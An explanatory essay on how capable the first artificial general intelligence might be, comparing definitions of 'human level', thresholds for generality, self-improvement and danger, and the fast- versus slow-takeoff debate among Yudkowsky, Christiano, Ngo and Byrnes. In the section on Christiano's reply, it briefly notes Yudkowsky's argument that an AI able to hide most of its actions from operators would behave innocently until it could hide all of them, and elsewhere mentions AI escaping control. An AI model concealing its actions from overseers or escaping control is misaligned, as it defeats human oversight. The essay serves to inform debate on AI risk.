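# How capable the first artificial general intelligence will be, and whether serious risk begins below human level

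## What "general", "human level" and "threshold" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to learn and reason across most kinds of cognitive task. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, performs well only on one task or a few related ones. A system can be general without being very capable. A five-year-old learns and reasons across most kinds of task, but does nearly all of them badly by adult standards. The word "general" therefore does not imply that the first AGI will be at least about as capable as an adult, or that serious danger begins at about that level, though people who discuss AGI often assume both. It remains an open question whether the first AGI could be no more capable than a five-year-old, and whether such a system could still be dangerous.

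The term "artificial general intelligence" has had a strong and a weak sense almost from the start, as the short history in Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues' *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) shows. Mark Gubrud coined it in a 1997 paper to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The book's definition was weaker. It required a system to solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve new ones, but not to meet any human standard.

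### Breadth and performance

In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate AI systems on a grid with separate scales for generality and performance. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. Performance is how high that standard is, measured against people. The examples below are theirs and date from September 2023.

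| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework online |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen | none yet |
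| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

A system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code about as well as the median skilled adult, but they were rated level 1, "emerging", because that was their standard at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is rated level 5 as a narrow system because it outperforms the world's best scientists at that one task.

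On this scheme a general system need not be clever, since "Emerging AGI" is only about as able as an unskilled human. But the grid has no cell for a general AI weaker than that, which is the case raised by the question about the child. Level 0 is for things that are not AI at all, and level 1 begins with an unskilled human.

The laboratory has since reworked the scheme, in which Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". In January 2026 the lead author and different colleagues published *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system's level as a floor of general ability with spikes of much greater ability above it. Two months later Burnell and colleagues replaced the single level with a profile of ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, each compared separately with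 humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single bar and reserves "AGI" for what the grid calls "Competent AGI". It also argues, where the grid only hints, that current models already surpass people in many respects and fall short mainly in generality, so the first system to clear the bar will already be superhuman at many tasks.

### Three ways to be far below human level

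"Far below human level" can describe machines that have almost nothing in common.

One possibility is a machine that is weak at everything, such as a system at the 5th percentile of adults on all ten of the DeepMind faculties. It could follow a conversation, learn a simple game and plan a short errand, but it would do all of them poorly. Most people probably picture something like this when they hear of a childlike AGI, but the example has to be imaginary because digital computers give their programs an advantage on some tasks. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's language models take in several books in seconds. Even children are not weak at everything. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik observes that rapidly changing minds make poor long-term planners, and she expects similar limitations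 in machines.

A machine can also be broad but uneven, as real general-purpose systems are. Morris and colleagues calculated in 2026 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in roughly the top 3% of human experts on a mathematics contest and the bottom 16% of people on a set of visual puzzles. Its average over the two was above the human average, but its weaker result was well below it. Anyone who calls such a system "below human level" is judging it by its weakest result rather than its average, often without noticing.

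A machine can also be strong at only a few things. Stockfish plays chess better than any human but can do nothing else, so its performance is superhuman while its breadth is far below a child's.

These profiles would be dangerous in different ways, if at all. A competent adult could check the work of a machine that was weak at everything, so any harm would have to come from careless use, from large numbers of such machines, or from people giving them authority they could not handle. A narrow system does damage mainly through the people who use it. The 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues attributes the risk from narrow AI, and from every level below "Expert AGI", mostly to human action, such as deliberate or accidental misuse.

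The risk from an uneven system is hard to judge, and the later paper on jaggedness gives arguments in both directions. A model with superb scientific reasoning and little sense of context might pursue a narrow objective without foreseeing the consequences. But its gaps would also make it depend on human help for any complicated plan, so it would be less likely to escape control. The paper also tentatively suggests that a system whose weakest abilities stay at the "emerging" level will have little effect on society, however strong its best abilities are, because getting anything done probably requires some minimum of memory and planning. It offers no measurements to support this and calls for empirical work.

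### Which humans, which tasks, at what cost and speed

In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (2025), Anthony Aguirre raises two objections to the phrase "human level". The first is that people differ so much at any given kind of mental work that no single level counts as human. The second is that ability has many dimensions, so an AI that equals people on some will be far ahead on others and behind on still others. The phrase has a definite meaning only when someone specifies a group of people and a set of tasks, and it then means performing as well as that group on those tasks.

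The reference groups differ widely. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the well-educated adult. Aguirre reserves "full AGI" for a system that matches top experts at essentially everything, and notes that no human meets that standard. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. According to The Decoder, he expects three to six years between them. People who agree about the facts of AI progress can therefore disagree by several years about when AGI will arrive, because they define it differently.

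Hardly any person could meet even the "Competent" standard in the 2023 grid across every field. "Competent" means the median among adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison for English prose is with fluent writers of English. To meet that standard in every field, a machine would have to be as good as the median lawyer at law, the median programmer at programming and the median translator at translation.

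Definitions also differ on which tasks count. Early definitions of AGI included physical work such as making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most researchers narrowed the definition to what a person can do at a computer, and some companies narrowed it further to the economically valuable part of that. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks, but they do require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. They do not specify what share of tasks a system must pass, though they guess that it is very high but less than all.

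A machine may match people and still have little practical effect if it costs too much to run. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI's o3 model improved greatly on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to test flexible reasoning. Their designer, François Chollet, put the cost at about $30 a puzzle in an efficient setting and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An ability that only a rich laboratory can afford at first could later become widely available, even if the best systems become no more capable.

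Speed complicates the comparison too. Burnell and colleagues measure it separately from the ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware, and note that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is worth far more than one that takes six hours. The test set-up can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test built from unfamiliar interactive environments, when it ran through the testers' standard software, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports both scores and finds no generally accepted test for AGI, which makes it hard to support the claims some executives made in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

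### Three thresholds

A threshold is a level of ability at which something important changes. People discussing the first AGI usually have one of three thresholds in mind, and often treat them as the same.

The generality threshold is the point, if there is one, at which a small gain in ability makes a system competent in most domains. If there is no such point, systems become general one skill at a time.

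The self-improvement threshold is the point at which AI contributes enough to AI research for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Some speed-up is not enough, because research tends to get harder as the easier discoveries run out, and AI's contribution has to grow faster than that difficulty. Past this threshold, a fast takeoff becomes possible, meaning a quick passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

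The danger threshold is the lowest ability at which a system could cause, or decisively help to cause, a catastrophe, given the state of the world at the time. The threshold can therefore move without any change in the AI. For example, a sudden gain in AI's ability to find software flaws might bring down power grids or banks if it came before their defences were ready, but do much less damage a few years later.

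"Human level" is often used to mean any of these thresholds, but it is only a proxy. Each threshold requires a particular set of skills, far fewer than an AI would need to match people at everything. Since AI acquires skills at very different rates, a system that gains the last skill needed for a threshold will probably already be superhuman at some of the others, and still very bad at many skills the threshold doesn't require. A missing ability is reassuring only if the harm in question depends on it; an AI could break into a bank, for example, without understanding grief.

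A machine also doesn't have to succeed in the way people do. The first chess programs to defeat grandmasters very likely judged positions less well than their opponents, but made up for it by searching far more moves. Go programs that could beat the best professionals turned out to have a blind spot that mid-level amateurs could exploit. Before these programs existed, people might have thought that playing at the top required the skills they lacked. AI research may allow similar substitutions. A system that is bad at choosing experiments could perhaps compensate by running a great many, and so approach the self-improvement threshold while still well below the level of a good human scientist.

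Human level may be insufficient for self-improvement as well as unnecessary. A machine exactly equal to one human researcher adds about one researcher's worth of progress. Any larger gain has to come from advantages that human researchers lack: people can copy the machine without loss, run it faster and share what one copy learns with all the others. Even then, a shortage of chips, electricity or data might hold research back.

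Using these terms loosely did little harm while AGI was far off. It matters more as AGI gets closer, because a gap of two or three years between thresholds determines what people have time to do.

A serious argument for using human level as a proxy for danger is that catastrophes may need many skills at once. The 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues argues that biological attacks and complex intrusions into computer systems require a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. If that is true of catastrophes generally, the danger threshold is close to broad competence, and "human level" is a tolerable shorthand for it. The 2023 paper places most concerns about human extinction higher still, at "Exceptional AGI" and above. By contrast, Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman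 in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

Developers already act as though one ability could be enough to create serious risk. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Mondaq's *Special Edition* explains that this rating means the model can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit well-protected systems unaided. The rating does not depend on the model's other abilities. However, it is a warning about what could happen, and no catastrophe has followed, so it cannot show where the threshold lies.

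### Late 2026 and four views

The best AI systems of late 2026 prove new results in mathematics, have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and have found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. They are still unreliable at some work that sounds ordinary. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Mondaq reports that machines that act in the world remain well behind people in complex and unfamiliar settings.

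Four views of what comes next start from roughly these facts. The first is that general ability will arrive suddenly, in a system that may be at human level or far above it. The second is that the earliest general systems will be weak and faulty and will improve gradually. The third is that human-level generality is harder to reach than most people expect, and that for a long time machines will be brilliant at some things and deficient at others. The fourth, which is compatible with any of the others, is that serious risk will begin before human level.

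## The case that general ability arrives in a jump

A weak AGI could be possible but never matter in practice. If ability rises steeply enough once a system becomes general, developers may go straight from systems with uneven abilities to one that surpasses adults, or they may build one with a child's abilities and see it overtake them within months. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, think something like this will probably happen. So does Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does.

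Yudkowsky has argued that AI could jump in ability at the generality threshold, and that it could also jump at the self-improvement threshold through feedback in AI research. Byrnes bases his case on the generality threshold, and thinks feedback would only shorten a transition that was already short.

### A chain reaction of improvements

The usual model of feedback comes from nuclear physics. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) applies this model to AI that improves AI. In the simplest version, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers.

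Suppose someone makes one improvement. It triggers k more, each of those triggers another k, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9, and 100 if k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, every improvement at least replaces itself, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round is bigger than the last, so growth is exponential.

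An increase in k therefore has a much larger effect when k is already close to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight improvements, while the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety. Yet the individual improvements are the same above the threshold of 1 as below it. Yudkowsky and Soares stress this in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adding uranium to a pile moves k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, and the neutrons don't change. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore take little comfort from smooth AI trends, such as the roughly exponential growth in the length of task that AI can complete.

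In the first nuclear chain reaction, a small change pushed a uranium pile past a threshold, and the timing of the neutrons determined how fast the reaction then grew. On December 2, 1942, in Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, of twelve inches, it kept rising and doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. By then k, the neutron multiplication factor, was only 1.0006. The level rose slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the decay of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

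The same is true of research. With k at 1.001, output takes about 690 rounds to double, which is thirteen years if each round of improvement lasts a week and a month if each lasts an hour. Growth continues once k passes 1, but a sudden jump also requires either short rounds or a k well above 1.

### What AI research would have to be like

Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy. He sets out three possibilities for k. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so an AI soon gains almost nothing from working on itself. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been in the world economy, and AI speeds up growth without any single system mattering much. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1.

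Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion because an AI could use its gains to enlarge its own mind, speed it up and rewrite the way it thinks. People have developed agriculture, science and computing over thousands of years, but they have not been able to use any of them to change their brains in these ways.

The model describes AI research only if several conditions hold. One is that AI makes all or most of the discoveries itself. As long as each advance requires people, progress depends on how many people there are and how fast they work, and a better AI cannot change either quickly. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up research are mainly relevant to this condition.

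k also has to stay above 1 as the easier discoveries run out, so a fast start is weak evidence of where the process ends. Suppose that each improvement triggers 1.2 more at first, and that this figure falls by a tenth every round. It drops below 1 in the third round, and the process stops after about eight improvements in all.

For ability to jump, each round of self-improvement also has to be short. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software or getting hold of existing computers resembles a nuclear pile running on prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost instantly. If each advance has to wait for a new chip factory or a training run of several months, growth is slower, as in a pile that depends on delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky thinks enough quick improvements are available to carry an AI well past human ability before it needs new factories, but nobody has measured whether they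 are. He notes that AI researchers have no theory comparable to Fermi's, which let Fermi calculate that his pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers.

None of these conditions requires an AI as good as a human scientist. Natural selection has no foresight and cannot draw on computer science research, yet it produced human intelligence by brute search through perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Yudkowsky infers that a machine less clever than human programmers could start an intelligence explosion by trying far more changes than they could and using each success immediately. As an upper limit on the ability needed, he imagines many copies of a fast machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, but his median guess is well below that.

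Yudkowsky also describes how this could be wrong. Mice would do no better than chance at redesigning mice, and a program that speeds up other programs does not become intelligent when someone runs it on itself repeatedly. AI may likewise contribute little to its own design until it can do real computer science, so people would have to bring it to that level themselves. He says his estimate rests mostly on ignorance. But if he is right, the first AGI could be well below human level and yet be followed only by strong ones.

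### Chimpanzees and humans

The case for a generality threshold starts from a comparison of human and chimpanzee brains. They have the same main parts, but the human brain is three or four times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have no extra module for engineering that would explain why they can reach the Moon. Brains in the human line grew gradually larger and better over millions of years, and at some point the consequences became enormous.

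Yudkowsky put the point more sharply in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so the change that made the difference cannot have been very large. Yet it made humans competent at things no ancestor had ever done, since the abilities that helped early humans chip handaxes and outwit one another were also enough for nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concludes that designs exist in which a small addition brings competence in many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across one.

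Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2013 that the fourfold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees "tells us very little", because most of what separates the two species is almost certainly in how their brains work. If enlarging an ape-like ancestor's brain had been enough, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner. If size alone did explain the gap, that would be alarming, because AI models grow so quickly. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. At that rate, a model becomes three or four times larger in under ten months.

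A more serious difficulty is that the argument compares two species but draws a conclusion about single minds. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can tell one another what they know. No one person could have reached the Moon alone, however large their brain. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that passing on knowledge explains the whole human jump. Other animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they have learned. Humans began to pass on what they learned as well, so their knowledge accumulated over generations. Pope concludes that the human case gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

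Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. They say language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest that the human threshold may instead have been a combination of abilities that worked only once each was good enough. AI might now be ahead of early humans on most of these abilities and behind on one or two, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. Fixing the last weak ability would then produce a jump. Yudkowsky also suggested in 2013 that humans may have only just crossed the communication threshold. People pass on skills slowly and with many errors, whereas AI systems might copy complete skills from one to another.

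Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model three or four times larger might be enough to cross the threshold, or that it might take a new architecture and a decade of research. Both possibilities are reasonable, but they make the argument very hard to test, because several years of steady progress would be compatible with either.

### Christiano's reply and Ngo's critique

Christiano considers the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. He argues that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees that could design tools, do science or build up a culture, so it is not surprising that they are bad at these things, or that fairly simple changes could have made them much better. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, while the great benefits of human intelligence go to groups. When conditions changed and selection began to favour these abilities,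 they could improve very quickly. Christiano thinks a quantity can leap when nobody is trying to increase it, but tends to rise steadily when people work on it directly. Developers are always trying to make AI more useful, so if generality makes it much more useful, they will accept extra cost or lower speed to get it early, and it will first appear in systems weaker than humans. This is part of his wider claim that a slightly worse AI nearly always comes before a better one.

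Yudkowsky thinks it very plausible that the first AI with human-like generality will be weaker than a human. But he doubts that it would stay weak, because its developers could give it a hundred times as much computing power and it might start out with skills that no early human had, such as writing code. He adds that smooth progress in ability can still produce abrupt changes in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious until it could hide all of them.

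*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 forum post, also raises a technical objection to Christiano's reading of evolution. It argues that natural selection moves only in small steps, so a rapid rise in ability means that some small steps bring large gains. Developers who deliberately pursue intelligence would be more likely to find such a step than a process that came across it by accident. A commenter defends Christiano by suggesting that there may have been no such step. Selection for general intelligence may have begun very late and then made steady progress, which looks sudden only in comparison with the long history before it.

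The most careful assessment of the dispute is by Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two questions and gives a rough credence for each:

- Are there simple changes to chimpanzees, or other animals, that would make them much better at accumulating culture? Ngo puts this at 50%.
- Will people continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems? Ngo puts this at 30%.

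In a comment under the post, he explains that "simple" means a change that about 100,000 years of moderate selection could produce. Christiano's argument requires the answer to both questions to be yes. Ngo does not say that the answers are independent, but if they are, the chance that both are yes is 15%. If either answer is no, the chimpanzee comparison is stronger evidence for a jump in AI, but it does not show that one will happen.

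On the first question, Ngo considers three explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture. He assigns 40% probability to the idea that culture is not very useful to animals without human-level thinking and social skills. Experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest how culture could quickly become much more useful as those skills improve. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of transmission has an expected length of 1/(1 − p), the same formula as for the chain reaction. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the expected length from 10 links to 20, which doubles the time a skill survives and can be built upon.

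Ngo's estimates, which he describes as very rough, give 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that culture would have helped chimpanzees but selection did not favour it directly. Another 40% goes to the difficulty of getting language started, since language is useless to a lone speaker and listeners have to worry about being deceived. The remaining 15% goes to the possibility that culture is too complex for a mind without other human abilities. The last two explanations, which together get 55%, both suggest that a skill can improve suddenly once its prerequisites are in place.

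Ngo's doubts about the second question apply more directly to AI. Researchers neglected neural networks, now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that someone who had never seen a culture would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from one. Developers may also be unable to aim at usefulness directly. They train AI on what they can measure and hope that the resulting skills carry over, which makes the process more like evolution than Christiano allows.

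Growing computing power could increase the effect of an idea that researchers have overlooked. If ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, steady growth in computing power keeps progress smooth even when ideas arrive irregularly. But if each multiplies the value of the other, an idea found ten years late has a far greater effect than it would have had originally. Ngo thought in 2020 that AI was probably moving towards the case where they multiply each other's value.

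Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and that seems about right. Evolution shows that ability rises steeply in some parts of the range of possible minds, but it is much weaker evidence that AI developers' current approach will lead to such a rise.

A further problem for the view is that broad but weak AI already exists. Chatbots have handled a very wide range of tasks since 2022, many of them badly, and have improved over several years without a sudden leap to superintelligence. Yudkowsky's answer, given in 2021 about GPT-3, is that such systems have a "weirdly shallow kind of generality" that comes from memorising patterns in huge amounts of data. On this account, the threshold is a deeper kind of generality that AI has yet to reach.

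### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

Byrnes (2025), *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff), gives the most detailed account of what that deeper kind might be. It argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. The evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure. Byrnes regards the cortex as one general learning method that starts out random and learns how the world works. A fairly small genome is enough to specify this method, and humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to it.

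Byrnes illustrates the difference with robots. Economists expect people to do a lot of research before AI can control a new kind of robot, and many AI researchers expect AI to do that research. Byrnes expects the research to be unnecessary. A person operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control gets much better within a few hours, using an ordinary brain. He expects that an AI with the same core would do likewise in any field.

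Byrnes answers four objections. One is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. He replies that simple ideas, such as wheeled suitcases, sometimes go undiscovered for a long time, though he concedes that this is rare where there is a lot of money to be made. Another is that a new method would just be more machine learning. He replies that learning methods differ enormously in how much they get from the same computing power.

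The other two objections concern language models, and his case against them has held up less well. Some people expect language models to reach superintelligence before any rival gets started. Byrnes says only that he does not believe it and that the world will soon find out. Others expect language models to discover the new method themselves. Byrnes thought they would remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, because they learn mainly by imitating human text and so could not go far beyond existing human knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with the new proofs that AI produced in 2026, including one of the Riemann hypothesis in November, since there were no existing proofs to imitate. In 2025, Byrnes had used the same hypothesis as an example of a problem that might remain unsolved even if billions of dollars were spent on it. The proofs weaken his conclusion less, because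 if AI can do original research, it may find the simple core sooner.

Byrnes had not changed his mind by the summer of 2026. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he argues that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation and much less from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A commenter objects that only a weaker claim is safe, namely that models get their basic concepts from imitation and later training reshapes them to varying degrees.

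### Why the human level would go by quickly

Systems that imitate human text become useful early, because the text already contains human-level answers. Byrnes's brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the difficulty would be in getting it to do anything impressive. After that, researchers could add more artificial neurons, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies had learned. Byrnes cannot think of anything that would make progress slow at that stage.

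Byrnes expects the step from the first impressive version to superintelligence to take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and between zero and two years of calendar time. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress in language models, implies millions of person-years. Byrnes estimates that training from scratch to adult level would need about a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest language models in 2022. A single gaming graphics card could do it, though perhaps only over many months. He expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. A machine with the abilities of a five-year-old would then exist for perhaps only a few days in the middle of a training run, and developers might never release it. His argument doesn't depend on self-improvement, because he thinks an AI that could greatly speed up AI research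 would already be good at everything else.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research disputes most of this in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that early versions of the new method would be inefficient. They might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while already beating people at some tasks. Developers would run these versions in existing huge data centres and combine them with language models and imitation to get results sooner. He expects that someone would have used a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

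Greenblatt also denies that a simple idea must be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet those models took many years to develop. Even AlphaZero is a doubtful example of a jump, since he estimates that a version properly tuned for each scale would need 30 to 300 times more computing to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play.

Byrnes returned to the question in February 2026 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and found no long series of small improvements adding up to a huge gain in the history of language models. If every AI method went through such a series, Greenblatt would probably be right that a new method will mature slowly. Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, not counting the switch in 2017–2018 to the transformer, the network design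 that all language models now use.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the original training cost. He suggests that the saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the software to the machines. His brain-like AI would not depend on a stock of training data, so only the last two factors would apply to it. Together they come to about 12 over seven years, far short of Greenblatt's thousand. Byrnes warns that he is not an expert and that one case is weak evidence. Other estimates are also much higher. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the gain from algorithms at about fourfold a year, though Byrnes thinks that figure counts some hardware gains twice.

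Scott Alexander accepts that AGI may need a new method but doubts that the method would bring a jump in ability. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he applies a rule of thumb that the wait for the next discovery will probably be about as long as the time since the last one. The transformer is nine years old, so an equally important idea has an even chance of arriving within nine years and a one in four chance within three. But he expects the big laboratories to stay with language models as long as the models keep improving. When progress stalls, he expects them to try alternatives, and progress to continue from the same level at about the same rate with the one that works.

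Which account is more likely depends on who develops the new method. Alexander is thinking of laboratories that want to beat their current products, while Byrnes is thinking of researchers who experiment with small models, publish freely and need very little money. These researchers could reach the simple core whether or not language models had stalled. If Byrnes's estimate of the computing required is several thousand times too low, small groups could not do this, and Alexander's account becomes much more likely.

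### If the jump never comes

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. They say this requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They think an unprecedentedly fast takeoff is "decently likely", but expect the same outcome from a slow one. Refuting the chain-reaction model or the chimpanzee comparison would therefore not refute their view of the danger of AI.

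A faster jump leaves people less time to prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if there may be thresholds ahead, it is unsafe to wait until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task, because very little time may be left by then. They compare this to watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken when humans are halfway to the Moon. By that point, after millions of years, only two days of the journey would remain. Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI he expects is 5 to 25 years away. Because it may look unimpressive until shortly before it surpasses people, he thinks researchers need to do the serious safety work while it still seems irrelevant.

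## The case that the first general systems will be weak and faulty

Engineers usually build a poor version of a machine before a good one. Paul Christiano based his 2018 case for a slow takeoff on this pattern. He argued that a worse version of AGI will come first because it is easier to build, and that it will have almost as large an effect on the world as the better version. If both claims are true, weak general systems will transform the economy before strong ones exist. If only the first is true, stronger systems might replace weak AGI before it has much effect.

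Christiano argues that weaker systems will come first because they would be profitable. If a developer can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He thinks the history of technology mostly supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. In 2018, he suspected that researchers could already build an AI that could in principle learn anything, but had not bothered because it would be too slow to be useful.

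Christiano also made a testable prediction that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years. That is about 2.8% growth a year, whereas doubling in four years would take about 19%. He was not certain of his prediction, and gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

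Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions come first but denies that they have nearly the same effect as later ones. An hour before Fermi's uranium pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced very little power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not simply slower aeroplanes. An AI that contains 19 of the 20 ideas behind a later one need not have 95% of its ability. For example, DeepMind's first AlphaFold impressed biologists, but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.

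Yudkowsky also expects laws and bureaucracy to keep weak AI from noticeably raising economic growth. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time if approval still takes months. He expects growth to stay ordinary until an AI is powerful enough to bypass the rules. Today's ordinary growth fits his view, but it doesn't refute Christiano's, since the economy has not doubled in a year.

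The two men disagree about whether an almost general AI would be useful but weak, like a slow steam engine, or useless, like one with no pistons. So far the first looks more likely. People found many uses for chatbots that invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, and developers made money from them while building better ones. But economic growth is nowhere near 19% a year, so Christiano's claim about the size of the effect remains untested.

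### An AGI no abler than a child

Someone asked on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, whether the first AGI might be no more capable than an average ten-year-old. In this scenario, developers work extremely hard to improve it but make slow progress, and it takes generations to become superhuman.

According to one reply, AI could get stuck there in several ways. There may be no single general ability to improve, so a machine with many superhuman skills could still fail because it lacks a few others, such as social skills. AGI might need a whole power station to run. Governments might allow it only under strict controls, as they do with nuclear power. People might lose interest, just as nobody now builds pyramids taller than Egypt's, although it would be easy. A race to build AGI might also end in a world war.

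Some of these barriers would last longer than others. High running costs would probably fall within a few years at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate. Loss of interest seems unlikely while companies compete to build the best models. Legal limits could last much longer, but only if every country able to build AGI enforced them.

The most detailed answer to the question is that AI would not stay at a child's level for long. Human brains seem to be little more than enlarged ape brains, so developers who reached chimpanzee level should be able to reach human level by making the system ten times larger, with a few design changes. There is also no sign that humans are close to a ceiling on intelligence. They are probably about the least intelligent species that could build advanced technology, since a less intelligent one would otherwise have done it earlier and left traces. It would be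 a strange coincidence if AI hit a barrier just below human level. This argument relies on the same comparison of brain sizes that Yudkowsky distrusted in 2013, but the point about coincidence doesn't depend on it.

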